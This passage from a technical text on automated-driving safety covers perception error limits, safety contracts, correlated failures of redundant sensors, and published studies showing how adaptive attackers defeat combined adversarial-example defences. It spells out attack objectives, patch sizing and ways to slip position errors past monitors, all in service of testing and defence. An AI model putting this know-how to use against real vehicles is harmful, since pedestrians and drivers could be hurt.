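| 50–75 m | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 38,000 hours |
| 175–200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ | 640 hours |

The last step divides each limit between components. For this, Yu and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory that measures a player's contribution by averaging the difference the player makes to every possible team. Their "players" are the accuracy, misses and false detections of a camera detector and a LiDAR detector that feed one tracker. They altered the detectors' outputs, measured the effect on the tracker and fitted a linear model:

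P(tracker miss) = φ₀ + Σ φⱼPⱼ

Each Pⱼ is a component's error or accuracy measure, and φⱼ is its Shapley value. LiDAR misses had nearly eight times the weight of camera misses (0.0231 against 0.0030), so reducing LiDAR misses improves the tracker more.

This last step is much weaker than the rest. In the final check, the tracker missed objects at a rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it meets the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, although the two rates are in different units. At ten frames a second, the measured rate is about five missed frames an hour. Some of those may be harmless single frames, but the test does not show that one-second misses are as rare as the limit requires.

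Yu and colleagues also leave phantom objects out of the calculation, so their numbers cover only one of the two goals. They argue that a car following RSS responds to phantom objects with little risk of collision.

An attack undermines the formula. The limit is about 300 times looser at 175–200 m than close to the car because distant misses seldom lead to collisions in the recorded traffic. But an attacker who designs a patch for the place and distance where a miss is fatal pushes the probability of a dangerous situation towards one. The method is still useful for finding the distances at which perception matters most, though its hourly rates can't serve as limits on attacks.

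### When a sensor error matters

Yu and colleagues count only errors that lead to a collision. Weast (2020) argues more generally, in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, that a sensing error should count as a failure only if it prevents the car from following its safety model. Weast, who worked at Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye, proposes RSS as that model. A car that misses an object 50 m off the road drives just as it would have if it had seen the object, and a detector that misses an object in one frame out of 60 is not necessarily unsafe. The running example supports his argument, because the car still stops when a patch hides the pedestrian from the network for the first second.

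Weast then argues for two independent sensing systems, one using cameras and the other radar and LiDAR, each able to drive the car alone. He multiplies their failure rates, so if each has a safety-relevant failure once in 10,000 hours, both fail together once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could show in a few months that each system achieves 10,000 hours between failures, but no fleet could directly demonstrate 100 million.

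That multiplication applies to an AND gate, and so to missed detections. If each system also brakes for a phantom object once in 10,000 hours, and either can trigger the brakes, the car brakes for a phantom object once in 5,000 hours. A million such cars driving an hour a day would have 200 episodes daily. Weast regards false detections as a matter of comfort, because they cause no crash if other drivers keep a safe distance. Many drivers don't, and NHTSA counted 47 crashes in its Honda investigation, which is hard to reconcile with treating unjustified braking as only a matter of comfort.

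Abbaspour and colleagues, at the chip maker Qualcomm, warn that a system-level view can also make a dangerous part look harmless. Their example is a Level 2 feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, so the system offers the feature and the driver accepts. The car may then leave its lane and hit another vehicle. The ratings are S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so the component gets QM rather than an ASIL. The analysis relies on the driver to check that the road is suitable, but the driver may not know the conditions. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because both severity and controllability are above zero.

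The same caution applies to splitting ASIL D into D(D) and QM(D). If the complex neural network gets the QM share and a simple radar-based brake gets the D share, the radar may protect a pedestrian the network misses. But if the network can also command the brakes, the radar does nothing to stop it from braking for a phantom object.

### Contracts between the parts

Engineers must check that the requirements on the parts fit together. An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a part's output must satisfy when its inputs meet a stated condition. *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) proposes contract-based safety for handling changing driving conditions. It also uses the term "incomplete redundancy" for sensors that overlap only partly, so that each carries a defined share of a requirement that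 none may be able to meet alone.

A simple set of contracts for the running example could read:

| Part | Condition | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Daylight, a pedestrian at least 40 pixels tall, and no pixel altered by more than ε | Detects her in three consecutive frames within the first ten |
| Tracker | Three consecutive detections by the 26th frame | Confirms her while she is at least 23 m away |
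| Planner and brakes | A pedestrian confirmed at least 23 m away, and a road that allows braking at 6 m/s² | Stops the car before it reaches her |

The network's guarantee satisfies the tracker's condition, and the tracker's guarantee satisfies the condition for the planner and brakes. If all the conditions on the outside world hold and every part meets its guarantee, the car stops.

Now the pedestrian wears a jacket with an adversarial patch. The patch changes some pixels by far more than ε, so the condition in the network's contract is false and the contract guarantees nothing. The network misses her, the tracker never receives three detections, and the planner never receives a confirmed pedestrian. The car hits her although no part has broken its contract, because "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Each supplier can still show that its part passed every test. LiDAR spoofing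 can violate the phantom-braking goal in the same way if the detector's contract assumes that every echo comes from the car's own laser. Weast's claim that a car following RSS should have no accidents is also a contract, and one of its conditions is that the car perceives other road users accurately.

Engineers can respond by making the network more robust to patches, so that its condition includes them. They can add a second channel whose condition does not depend on the camera image. Or they can monitor the condition and make the car slow down when the condition fails, although an attacker may then trigger the monitor to cause unnecessary braking. All of these options require contracts that state their conditions explicitly, and a single network that turns sensor data directly into a driving path has no internal boundary at which to write such contracts.

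Under the requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues draft for the motorway detector, monitoring can miss position errors too large for the accuracy requirement to cover. The detector must lose less than 1 percent of its accuracy when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 m. A check every ten minutes triggers recalibration or a switch to other sensors if the error exceeds 10 m, and another check reacts if the position drifts by more than 3 m in 30 seconds. An attacker who slowly shifts the satellite position by 8 m could avoid triggering either check, even though the error exceeds the 5 m limit of the accuracy requirement.

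## Checking whether safeguards fail independently under attack

Weast multiplied the failure rates of two sensing systems to estimate one joint failure in 100 million hours. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the systems fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the other's chance of failing. An attacker has strong reason to look for something that makes both fail at once, so engineers need to know how wrong the estimate can be and what they could assume instead of independence.

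### The covariance formula

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, examined a computer network with two intrusion detectors, where an attack goes unnoticed only if both detectors miss it. Similarly, if a car brakes when either of two channels detects a pedestrian, it fails to brake for her only if both channels miss her.

Let θ_A(x) be the probability that safeguard A fails against a particular attack x, and θ_B(x) the same for B. If the next attack is x with probability P(x), then A's overall failure probability, Q_A, is the average of θ_A(x) weighted by P(x). Q_B is the same average for B. Littlewood and Strigini assume that A and B fail independently once the attack is fixed. Both then fail against x with probability θ_A(x)·θ_B(x), and averaging over all attacks gives

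P(both fail) = Σ P(x)·θ_A(x)·θ_B(x) = Q_A·Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The second step uses the definition of covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if attacks that usually defeat A also tend to defeat B, and negative if B tends to withstand them.

Suppose a vehicle has two safeguards, A and B, and faces two equally likely types of attack, a printed patch and a laser. Each safeguard fails against one type with probability 0.9 and against the other with probability 0.1, so it fails half the time overall, and the product rule gives a joint failure probability of 0.25. If both safeguards are weak against the patch, the true probability is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)/2 = 0.41. If A is weak against the patch and B is weak against the laser, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for either type. These cases look the same when testers report only an average for each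 safeguard, so Littlewood and Strigini want results broken down by type of attack.

The two best safeguards may make a poor pair. Suppose a camera network fails against 40 percent of patch attacks and 2 percent of laser attacks. If it is paired with a second camera network that has the same failure rates, patch attacks defeat both 16 percent of the time, even if their failures are otherwise unrelated. A LiDAR detector that fails against 10 percent of patch attacks and 70 percent of laser attacks is worse on average. But replacing the second camera network with it reduces joint failures from 16 to 4 percent for patches, while raising them only from 0.04 to 1.4 percent for lasers. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for designing each layer to be strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others.

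### When the attacker chooses the attack

The weights P(x) describe how often each attack occurs, and the attacker controls them. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. A designer who wants a guarantee should therefore replace the average with the worst case:

worst case = max over x of θ_A(x)·θ_B(x)

When both safeguards are weak against the patch, the attacker always uses the patch, and the chance of a joint failure rises from 0.41 to 0.81. When the safeguards have opposite weaknesses, the chance stays at 0.09 because neither type of attack works better than the other. The worst case may be too pessimistic for an attacker who doesn't know which type works, but someone could find out by buying one of the cars and experimenting on it.

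If either channel can trigger the brakes, opposite weaknesses help with only one of the two vehicle-level goals. The table assumes, for illustration, that the same probabilities apply to missed detections and to phantom objects:

| | Same weakness | Opposite weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels miss the pedestrian, attack types equally likely | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Both channels miss her, attacker chooses the type | 0.81 | 0.09 |
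| At least one channel reports a phantom, attack types equally likely | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| At least one channel reports a phantom, attacker chooses the type | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Even the worst-case product assumes that the safeguards fail independently once x is fixed, which is hard to believe if x is as broad as "a printed patch". Low sun can dazzle a camera and add noise to a LiDAR's readings, so the same patch might defeat both channels in the evening but neither at noon. Littlewood and Strigini's remedy is to divide the attacks more finely, including by the conditions in which they occur. The covariance within a type nearly disappears once at least one safeguard has a nearly constant failure probability across that type. For the car, this means separate results for each combination of attack, distance and lighting.

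Designers who still cannot justify assuming independence can use a bound that does not require it. Two safeguards cannot fail together more often than the stronger one fails, so the joint probability for each attack is at most the smaller of θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). In the example, the worst case rises from 0.81 to 0.9 for the shared weakness, and from 0.09 to 0.1 for the opposite weaknesses. Dropping the assumption therefore makes little difference when the safeguards have opposite weaknesses.

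### Why separate development does not make failures independent

A manufacturer cannot assume that two channels fail independently just because their suppliers never speak to each other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain why, using a model by Eckhardt and Lee. The model treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write for a task. An input's difficulty is the probability that a randomly drawn program gets it wrong. Two isolated teams amount to two independent draws, so their programs fail independently on any given input. But some inputs are harder than others, so if the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, and the second program is then more likely to fail too.

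The probability of joint failure is therefore the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, which is the covariance formula for two safeguards with the same θ. Because a variance cannot be negative, this probability is never lower than the square of the average difficulty. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, each program fails with probability 0.0058. Squaring that gives 0.0000336, but the true probability of joint failure is 0.0037, 110 times as high.

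Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting among three versions still made failures about ten times rarer on average, although some of the voting systems were less reliable than some single versions. So engineers can expect diversity to help in general, but they can't know how much it has helped in their own car.

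Neural networks also tend to fail together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, trained pairs of small image classifiers and measured the correlation between their errors, which would be 0 if the errors were independent and 1 if the networks always failed together. Pairs with the same training data, architecture and method of setting the initial weights had a correlation of 0.71 on handwritten letters and 0.73 on small photographs. When all three differed, the correlations were still 0.58 and 0.65, and nearly all of the improvement came from separate training data. The correlation was lower, about 0.24, for networks given views of three-dimensional digits from different angles. Training two networks specifically to make different errors brought the correlation on letters below 0.3, but lowered their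 average accuracy from 91 to about 72 percent.

For two networks that each fail with a small probability p, Gottschalk and colleagues give the approximation

P(both fail) ≈ ρ·p + p²

Weast's systems each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in 100 million hours. A correlation of 0.24 would shorten that to about 42,000 hours, and a correlation of 0.01 to about a million. Camera and radar failures may well be less correlated than errors on two views of a digit. However, nobody attacked the digit classifiers, and an attacker who builds a patch on one network and relies on it to transfer to another is deliberately looking for errors they share.

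Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation between failures is low enough for the product rule takes about as much test data as proving the safety of the whole system directly, so measuring the correlation does not spare a manufacturer that testing.

### Assumptions that could replace independence

If a manufacturer can't demonstrate statistical independence, it needs other assumptions that engineers can check against particular attacks.

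One assumption is a cap on how many channels an attacker can compromise. A voting system can then include enough uncompromised channels to outvote the rest, under the 2f + 1 rule discussed with sensor fusion. But the cap needs a justification. Littlewood and Strigini take the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, any one of which can do the job if the rest fail. Destroying all 13 buildings takes nearly 13 times the work of destroying one. But an attacker who finds a software defect common to all the servers can enter them all with little more effort than entering one. An attacker might need to enter only one server if damage there can spread to the others.

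In a car, the cap on how many safeguards can be wrong at once has to be based on how many safeguards an attack reaches, not how many devices the attacker uses. Suppose a camera, a LiDAR and a radar vote, and the engineers assume that at most one can be wrong. A patch might affect only the camera, and a counterfeit radio echo only the radar, but all three sensors can detect an object placed at the kerb. To test the cap, engineers can take each attack channel on the agreed list and mark every safeguard it reaches. If one attack reaches two of the three sensors, they need evidence that it cannot fool both to justify a cap of one.

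Engineers can also argue that attacks on different safeguards need separate equipment or access. An attacker could hide a pedestrian from the camera by putting a patch on her jacket in advance, but hiding her from the LiDAR with a laser requires someone at the roadside to keep the beam on a moving sensor. If either channel can trigger the brakes, both attacks must also work during the same 2.4 seconds. The argument is reasonable, but it weakens as equipment gets cheaper or if someone publishes a working design. It fails if one object can defeat both channels, for example by combining a printed pattern that fools the camera with a shape that the LiDAR detector overlooks. Testers should therefore try to carry out both attacks with one device. The argument also doesn't apply when the attacker's goal is phantom braking, since the laser alone may be enough.

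A stricter approach is to measure each safeguard on the assumption that the others have already failed. For any attack x,

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

This is true whether or not the failures are independent. If the last factor is at most 5 percent for every attack on the list, the joint probability is also at most 5 percent, however often A fails. To estimate that factor, testers collect attacks that defeat A and run them against B. They then modify the attacks to defeat B as well, as an adaptive attacker would. Experiments on combined defences show how much this step can matter. If B does not fail in 59 representative trials of an attack, its failure probability is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. That number of trials is manageable, but the result applies only to the attack tested.

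This test can also expose a hidden dependence between the parts. Suppose the LiDAR software saves time by searching only where the camera has flagged a possible pedestrian. It may have an excellent detection rate in ordinary tests, but it will miss every pedestrian the camera misses.

### When the attacker's effort adds up

Another option is to assume that defeating two safeguards takes more work than defeating one. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) calculate how much more work it takes when three encrypted channels connect an electric motor to its controller. The system acts on whatever at least two channels agree on, so an attacker has to forge messages on two channels. To do that, the attacker must find both encryption keys by trying one possible key after another.

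Let τ be the share of the possible keys that the attacker can afford to try. If all the channels use the same key, the attack succeeds with probability τ. If the keys differ, the best strategy is to work on one channel until its key turns up and then spend the remaining effort on another. An attacker who finds the first key after searching a share s has a chance of τ − s of finding the second. Adding this up over all values of s from 0 to τ gives

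P(finding two keys) ≈ τ²/2

An attacker with enough effort to search a tenth of the keys has a 10 percent chance of defeating one channel, but only a 0.5 percent chance of defeating both. The product rule would give 1 percent. The actual chance is lower because effort spent on one channel is no longer available for the other.

By the same formula, separate keys more than triple the effort an attacker needs for a 20 percent chance of success, and raise it almost tenfold for a 2 percent chance. For any chance of 50 percent or more, the factor is only about 1.7 to 2. Separate keys therefore add a lot only where protection is already strong. Protection is probably weak against many patch attacks on undefended detectors, so separate keys would add little there.

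Several conditions of the model are also doubtful for perception networks:

- **Finding one key does not help to find the next.** Gashi and colleagues leave the opposite case to later work, but a patch designed for one camera network is often a good starting point for attacking another.
- **The attacker has to guess.** With white-box access, gradients show which changes to a patch will help.
- **Each installation needs a new search.** A patch designed once may work on every car of the same model, so the cost of designing it hardly matters if the attacker can reuse it thousands of times.

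The effort argument is more convincing for digital secrets, such as the separate keys with which vehicles sign their radio messages.

Gashi and colleagues also consider flaws that reduce the attacker's effort to almost zero, such as a weakness that a supplier introduced deliberately and the attacker knows about. Suppose five suppliers sell suitable products and one of the products has such a flaw. If every channel uses the same product, there is a 20 percent chance that all the channels are compromised. If each of the three channels uses a different supplier, this flaw cannot give the attacker a majority. But if more than half of the products on the market are flawed, using several suppliers makes a compromised majority more likely.

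The same reasoning gives a mixed result for the car with two channels, either of which can trigger the brakes. If the channels come from two of the five suppliers instead of one, the chance that the flaw hides the pedestrian from both falls from 20 percent to zero, but the chance that at least one channel is compromised doubles to 40 percent. One compromised channel is enough to cause phantom braking. Gashi and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in industrial safety systems, where an attacker can trigger a needless shutdown through one channel but has to compromise all of them to prevent a necessary shutdown. Counting suppliers can also overstate their independence, because two companies that adapt the same publicly available network may both pass on any weakness in it.

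### A checklist of common causes

exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* explains dependent failure analysis as a method for determining whether a single event or cause can violate a safety goal through elements that should be independent. Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) has a clause on this analysis and an annex with a framework for identifying such failures. But the standard covers only malfunctioning electronic systems. Sari and Reuss (2019), in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, propose ways to extend the analysis to the performance limits that ISO 21448 covers. Engineers can extend it to attacks by asking, for every pair of safeguards under an AND gate, whether the two share any of the following:

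| Shared element | How it can defeat both safeguards | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | One patch or dazzling light spoils the data for every network that reads the camera | Corrupt the sensor's data and see which safeguards still work |
| Training data | Both networks have the same gaps, or learned from the same examples that an attacker planted | Build attacks on one network and run them unchanged on the other |
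| Backbone network (the layers that process sensor data for several tasks) | One altered input misleads the detector and also the check on the detector | Design attacks against the backbone's output instead of the detector's |
| Clock | Wrong timestamps put moving objects in the wrong place in several channels | Shift the timestamps by 0.1 to 0.8 s |
| Calibration | A misaligned sensor makes correct detections appear to contradict each other | Rotate one sensor by 1 degree, which moves the pedestrian about 1 m sideways at 60 m |
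| Localisation | A false satellite position misplaces the car on its map and misplaces objects that other vehicles report | Shift the car's estimated position slowly by several metres |
| Map supplier | One false map entry misleads the planner and the check on the planner | Add a wall or remove a crossing in the map |
| Physical object | One object fools the camera, LiDAR and radar | Let testers build one object to defeat all three |

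Accidental faults are a useful source of tests for several of these rows. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues faults in cameras, LiDAR and radar, and provides 94 software routines that simulate them. Misalignment, timing errors, lost data and a crashed communication link can each affect all three kinds of sensor. Possenti and colleagues warn that slow calibration drift is especially hard to notice because the system keeps operating while its sensors' readings gradually diverge.

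Their timing fault delays camera or LiDAR data by up to 0.8 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 m. If only the camera data arrives late, the two channels can place the pedestrian up to 11 m apart. A car that brakes only when both agree may then treat her as two unconfirmed objects. The routines process each sensor's data separately, so to simulate a common cause, testers have to schedule matching faults in several sensors at once.

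If engineers find a shared cause using the checklist that can defeat both channels, they should add it to the fault tree as its own branch, under an OR gate beside the branch that requires both channels to fail. The shared cause is then a minimal cut set with one member. Adding a second clock or map supplier may remove such a branch, but buying more equipment cannot remove the cause in the last row of the table, because all the sensors must observe the same street.

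Under ISO 26262, as Sari and Reuss explain, if engineers cannot assign the split requirements to sufficiently independent parts, each requirement inherits the original ASIL. In the running example, engineers would have to develop both the camera and LiDAR channels to ASIL D instead of B(D), which would raise the cost from 40 to 100 on Parker and colleagues' scale.

That extra spending does not stop one object from fooling both channels. If an attack can defeat both, engineers should count them as one safeguard against it and look for another that it cannot defeat.

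## Why several weak defences together often stay weak

The covariance formula describes how two safeguards perform against a given set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker can build a new attack to defeat both. This is easiest when all the defences read the same camera image. A manufacturer might add an image filter, a second network and a monitor that checks for patches to its pedestrian detector. Each may stop some attacks, but the combination is much stronger than its best part only if it is hard to find one altered image that defeats them all.

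### One objective with a term for each defence

To search for such an image, the attacker expresses everything it must achieve as a single number and lets an optimiser make that number as small as possible. With a network F and two attack detectors, D₁ and D₂, the number could be

loss(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖² + c·J(F(x′), t) + λ₁·max(0, D₁(x′)) + λ₂·max(0, D₂(x′))

- ‖x′ − x‖² is the squared distortion, meaning the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. It keeps the altered image x′ close to the original x.
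- J(F(x′), t) is a penalty that shrinks as the network's output approaches the attacker's target t, such as "empty road".
- D₁(x′) and D₂(x′) are positive when a detector raises an alarm. Each of these terms drops to zero once its detector accepts the image.
- c, λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weight of the terms. The attacker tries several values.

At each step, the optimiser follows the gradient of the whole sum, so it searches for changes that improve all the terms together. If the manufacturer adds a third detector, the attacker adds a third term and runs the same program again. For a printed patch, the attacker replaces the distortion term with a limit on the patch's area and averages the other terms over many simulated views.

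A simplified model shows why each extra defence may cost the attacker little. Suppose a defence fails once the image has moved one unit in a particular direction, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the directions for two defences. The smallest change that defeats both has length

√(2/(1 + ρ))

If the directions coincide (ρ = 1), adding the second defence does not lengthen the change the attacker needs. If they are perpendicular (ρ = 0), the length needed to defeat both rises only from 1 to 1.41. With n perpendicular directions it is √n, so 100 such defences make the change only ten times as long. An image with millions of pixel values has room for far more than 100 perpendicular directions. The length grows quickly only when the directions oppose each other, and at ρ = −1 no change defeats both defences.

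### Three combined defences in 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this idea on three combined defences, using attacks designed with full knowledge of each.

Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few, so the two seem to complement each other. The specialist ensemble has one classifier for all ten handwritten digits and 20 others that each handle a subset. An attack has to make every classifier that covers the target digit vote for it. The last defence combines three unrelated detectors and rejects an image if any of them flags it.

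The table gives the average distortion that the attacks needed, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

| Defence | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small photographs | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialist ensemble | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | Small photographs | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

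Feature squeezing more than tripled the distortion needed to fool the network on images of digits, but most of that increase came from reducing the colours to black and white. The three detectors raised the distortion needed by about 60 percent. A distortion of 0.18 spread evenly over a small photograph changes each pixel value by less than one brightness step out of 255.

The combined figure of 0.601 is odd because it is lower than the figure for colour reduction alone, yet an image that passes every check should also fool the classifier after colour reduction. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. Figures like these are upper limits on how much an attacker must change an image, and a better search can lower them.

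He and colleagues also ran attacks built for one detector against the other two. Attacks on two of the detectors fooled the third at least 92 percent of the time, but attacks built for the third fooled the others only 18 and 21 percent of the time. The joint attack still defeated all three. A transfer test can therefore reveal a shared weakness, but a low transfer rate does not show that a joint attack will fail.

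### Ensembles and a consistency check

Developers responded by designing the parts to differ. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences, including three ensembles of this kind. Most of the developers of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

The training of one ensemble rewarded its networks for differing in their second-choice predictions. Its reported accuracy under attack was 48 percent, but the developers' main attacks had taken only ten steps. Larger steps cut accuracy to 26 percent, and taking 250 of them cut it to 10 percent. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack brought it to zero. A second ensemble gave each class a binary code and trained a separate network for each digit. Its accuracy fell from 57 percent to under 5 percent. A third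 took a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three outputs and attacked the average, which cut accuracy to 1.5 percent.

They also attacked a consistency check for speech recognition. The check transcribes part of a recording, starting from the beginning, and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. If they differ too much, it raises an alarm. The attacker's loss needs a term for each transcript:

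L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′_pre), t_pre)

Here x′_pre is the opening part of the altered recording, and t_pre is the matching part of the target sentence t. If the attacker instead aims the opening at the full recording's current transcript, the two terms conflict, because that transcript keeps changing during the search. Aiming both at the target sentence removes the conflict. The median distortion rose from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 sound levels, and every attack succeeded.

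Adding a defence can even reduce robustness. Tramèr and colleagues examined a method that discards random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Combined with adversarial training, the method kept 32 percent accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone kept over 40 percent. They suspect that the reconstruction step weakened the attacks used in training, so the network never learned to resist strong ones.

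### Evaluations since 2024

Combined defences still fail in similar ways. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a network that combines several defences. It examines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the answers from several of its layers. A standard set of attacks left it with 62 percent accuracy on one set of small photographs and 48 percent on another. The rule for combining the answers gave misleading gradients, so they replaced it with a plain average, built attacks on that version and ran them on the original network. Accuracy fell to 11 and 14 percent respectively. Their first report overstated the damage because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

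Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, built a detector that combines two scores. One measures whether a network's layers are consistent with each other, and the other measures whether its answer stays stable when the image changes slightly. They set the alarm threshold so that about 5 percent of clean images would trigger it, then attacked the classifier and the combined score together. The system withstood only 21 to 23 percent of the attacks. In the rest, the classifier was wrong and no alarm sounded. With an adversarially trained classifier, the system withstood about 93 percent, though much of that improvement probably comes from the classifier itself, which is harder to fool. Yun and colleagues add that stronger attacks on the detector have yet to be tried.

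A false-alarm rate of 5 percent would also be a problem on the road, because at ten images a second it means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Yun and colleagues found that the rate can rise when image conditions change. If the car brakes on every alarm, each added detector makes phantom braking easier to cause.

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) is the strongest recent argument for combining defences. The system classifies an image with two measures of similarity and raises an alarm if the answers disagree. One measure responds to small changes spread across many of the network's internal features, and the other to large changes in a few. Li and Shoukry prove that no change up to a fixed size can make both measures choose the same wrong class, provided that the classes are far enough apart and no feature changes by more than 3/16 of its original value. A strong patch could exceed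 the 3/16 limit.

In tests with standard attacks, the system caught every attack on images that met the conditions. About 3,000 of 5,000 images met them for one network, but only about 500 for another. Over all the images, the basic version caught 81 percent of the weaker attacks on the first network and 85 percent on the second. Its reported precision implies false alarms on about 5 percent of clean images for the first network and 44 percent for the second.

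*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the running example. It tested 11 patch defences on pedestrian detectors, one at a time, and found that adaptive attacks could get past many of them. Some held up better because their complexity or randomness made useful gradients hard to obtain. One of these, PAD, takes about 30 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels over 400 m in that time.

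Two others, Zmask and Jedi, held up for the more reassuring reason that a patch that avoids the signs they look for also becomes worse at hiding people. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the network, and Jedi looks for unusually irregular image texture. But both were weaker than the best defence against ordinary patches. Average precision, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 100, was 57 with Zmask and 59 with Jedi, compared with 77 with the best defence and 31 with none.

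### Athena's case for many weak defences

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue in *ATHENA* that earlier combinations of defences failed because they were too small. Athena trains each classifier on images transformed in a different way, such as by rotation, compression or denoising, and combines the classifiers' outputs by voting or averaging. Meng and colleagues used 72 such classifiers for handwritten digits and 22 for small photographs. Larger and more varied groups generally made fewer errors under attack.

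How far this evidence goes depends on the attackers:

- An attacker unaware of Athena attacked an ordinary classifier. Athena usually made fewer errors than two established defences, but this attacker had no reason to look for an image that fools the whole group.
- A black-box attacker trained a substitute network on Athena's answers and transferred attacks from it. At a medium attack strength, 60 percent still worked, compared with 72 percent against an undefended classifier. Another black-box attack, which searched using only Athena's final labels, needed much larger changes than it did against the undefended classifier.
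- A grey-box attacker knew some of the classifiers, and a white-box attacker knew all of them. Attacks succeeded more often as this knowledge grew.

The main white-box test is much weaker than joint optimisation. It attacks one classifier at a time with the single-step fast gradient sign method, adding up the changes until enough classifiers are wrong. It doesn't recheck classifiers it has already fooled, so a later change may undo an earlier success. Even so, the share of successful attacks rose from 7.4 percent at a small distortion limit to 71.8 percent at a large one. A second white-box attack optimised over all the classifiers together, but it averaged over generic rotations, shifts and noise instead of targeting Athena's own transformations.

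Meng and colleagues reply that strong attacks are slow to compute and easy to notice. The strongest took 34 seconds per image, which is not long for making a patch that can be reused. Heavy distortion matters less on a jacket, where a bold pattern looks normal. An added detector caught 89.8 percent of the white-box attacks on digits, but nobody had designed those attacks to evade it. That detector came from the same research as one of the three that He and colleagues had already defeated together. Athena shows that variety hinders an attacker who ignores the defences or attacks them one by one, but not that 22 weak classifiers withstand a well-optimised joint attack.

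### When combining helps, and how to check

Combining defences helps when changing the input to defeat one makes the other harder to defeat. Yun and colleagues measured this conflict by comparing the direction that fools the classifier with the direction that lowers their layer-consistency score. The median cosine between the two was −0.762, which in the simplified model above makes the joint attack 2.9 times as large as either attack alone. Most joint attacks on the complete detector still succeeded, because the allowed distortion was large enough.

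Testers can check for a conflict in a vehicle by computing the same cosine for the pedestrian detector and the patch monitor on recorded approaches from 60 m. They should then find the smallest patch that defeats each one alone and the smallest that defeats both. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that testing at a single distortion limit can make a failed attack look like robustness, so testers should try a range of patch sizes. If the joint attack fails, they should rewrite its objective and try again before attributing the failure to the defences, because the conflict in the speech attack disappeared once both terms had the same target.

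A combination can also gain strength if the attacker cannot observe one of the defences or compute its gradients. Missing gradients alone are weak protection, because an attacker can run the real defence but compute gradients through a smooth substitute, or average gradients over the defence's random choices. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that a varied ensemble that picks its members at random can make a standard gradient attack fail. When the members shared one architecture, the same attack found images that fooled all of them.

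Testers therefore need the vehicle's full software and permission to replace any part with a substitute that is easier to attack. They should also run attacks that use no gradients, and check that every attack eventually succeeds each time once the distortion limit is removed. An attack that doesn't is probably faulty. Before anyone relies on a defence staying secret, a separate team should buy a car and try to recover the defence from its software and behaviour.

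Finally, the attacker may run out of room. A jacket panel measuring 50 by 40 cm covers only about 150 pixels in the example camera's image at 60 m, and about 700 at 28 m. Within that area, the pattern has to satisfy every term of the objective using printable colours, and it has to keep working when the light changes or the cloth folds. If defeating the detector takes 0.1 m² of pattern but defeating the detector and monitor together takes 0.3 m², adding the monitor makes the attack too big for the 0.2 m² panel.

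Testers can check this by printing the best joint patches at several sizes and driving towards a dummy that wears them. Zheng and colleagues tested printed patches only up to 9 m, and the patches became less effective as distance increased, so close-range results may not apply at 60 m. The tests should record every frame, because the joint patch has to keep the tracker from getting the three consecutive detections it needs in time.

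## Setting the share carried by the perception network

Before engineers give part of the pedestrian goal to a radar or a cautious planner, they need to know how much of it the camera network can carry alone. They can train the network on attacked images, or run it inside a procedure that has a mathematical guarantee. Most published results for both report errors per image. The car in the running example fails only if the errors last, so engineers need to convert the figures before writing them into a requirement.

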